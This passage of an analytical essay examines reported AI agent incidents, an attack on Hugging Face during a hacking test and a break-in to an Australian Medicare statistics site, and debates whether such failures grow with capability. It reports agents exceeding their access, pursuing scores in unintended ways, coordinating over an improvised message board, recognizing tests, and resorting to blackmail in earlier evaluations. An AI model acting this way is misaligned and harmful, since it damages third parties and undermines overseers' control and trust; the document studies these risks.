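The investigation was less independent than its title suggests. OpenAI did not pay for it, but chose the dates it covered, supplied the records and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. They also relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They admit it made errors and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

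These weaknesses cast doubt on the details much more than on the central fact. Hugging Face had its own logs of the break-in, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to deny responsibility if it could.

### The Medicare portal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, but the agent that broke into an Australian government website was supposed to be researching public spending on medicine.

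Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research agency. It then broke into a site that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server, and that three other agencies may have been affected, though nobody had confirmed this.

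The government said that the agent had not reached anyone's medical records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out that the site held no such records, so the government's statement may be little evidence of the agent's restraint.

Services Australia, which runs the site, confirmed that the weakness existed. But it had not noticed the break-in and learned of it from OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government was also investigating why its own systems had missed it. Much of what is known about the agent's actions still comes from OpenAI, so the evidence is less independent of the company than in the Hugging Face case, even though the victim was a government.

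OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, in an email to a public mailbox for security tips. Staff found the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable". OpenAI said it had needed time to establish the facts.

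The incident strengthened the case for an Australian AI safety law in 2027, but OpenAI had reported it after a delay and about as quietly as it could. This behavior fits a company trying to limit embarrassment much better than one trying to frighten governments into regulating.

### From a break-in to extinction

Hugging Face lost private code and had to rebuild some of its systems, and Australia set up a taskforce. Nobody died in either incident. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the attack faded as their runs ended.

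Some technical readers think the word "rogue" is misleading. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI," and wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that only the speed and autonomy of the agents' moves were new, and recommends familiar precautions, such as limiting what each credential can do.

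This is a fair account of the break-in, but the argument for the danger never depended on malice, and OpenAI's agents did pursue a score in ways their makers didn't want. The incidents don't show a system that continues after people notice it, gathers resources for years and defeats everyone who tries to stop it.

Carlsmith's estimate shows how much this gap matters. Suppose the incidents persuade a reader to raise the chance that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 60%, and the chance that some systems seek power in very damaging ways from 65% to 80%. The overall estimate rises from about 5% to about 9%. It stays that low largely because the incidents give the reader no new reason to change the 40% chance that humanity would permanently lose power as a result.

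The incidents are better evidence of catastrophic risk. The swarm Amodei fears, which would take over a large part of the internet, would do more of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It could be catastrophic even if it killed no one and was eventually removed.

### Do failures grow with capability?

Proponents answer that today's failures are small because today's systems are weak. A more capable system can find more ways to raise its score, including ways its makers never considered, and it can do more damage when it uses one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get.

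There is some experimental support for the proponents' theory. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained programs of varying ability to maximise flawed scores. More capable programs often earned higher scores while doing worse at what the designers wanted. For example, in a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, a more capable program kept cars from joining the motorway so that those already on it could drive faster. In some cases the behaviour changed abruptly once a program was capable enough. These programs were far simpler than a language model.

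The Hugging Face attack also supports the theory. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

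But the attack also had causes that a developer can remove. OpenAI says that some of the agents' training happened while other agents were using an improvised message board and an unintended route to the internet. The training may have taught them to cooperate in this way. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, and that it had switched some of them off for the test. If so, the attack is evidence of careless testing as well as of capable models. Outsiders have not verified either statement.

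Newer models don't always behave worse, either. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in scenarios like those where Claude Opus 4 had done so. A sceptic can see this as ordinary engineering, with a company finding and fixing a fault. However, the newer model also recognized more often that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

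A growing number of incidents doesn't show that models are getting worse. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching through what it described as billions of agent runs. If a company found 10 serious break-ins in 2 billion runs one year and 20 in 8 billion the next, the number would have doubled while the rate halved. The public usually hears about the incidents but seldom learns how many runs there were.

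Even a falling rate of failure might not be reassuring, because the harm also depends on how much damage each failure causes. If a new model misbehaves half as often but causes ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage per run is five times as high. The British tests suggest that the possible damage is growing quickly, but they don't show how often models misbehave.

Proponents also have to avoid an argument that no evidence could count against. They treat a visible failure as a warning, and some would treat a year without one as a sign that models had learned to hide their failures. Both inferences can be reasonable, but if every outcome supports the theory, the outcomes aren't testing it. Investigating how training produced a particular failure would be a better test. According to The Decoder, METR has called for outside researchers to get enough access to trace misbehaviour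 to specific training runs and check whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. The sceptics' case would be stronger if such remedies kept working on more capable models, while the same failures coming back in new forms would strengthen the proponents' case.
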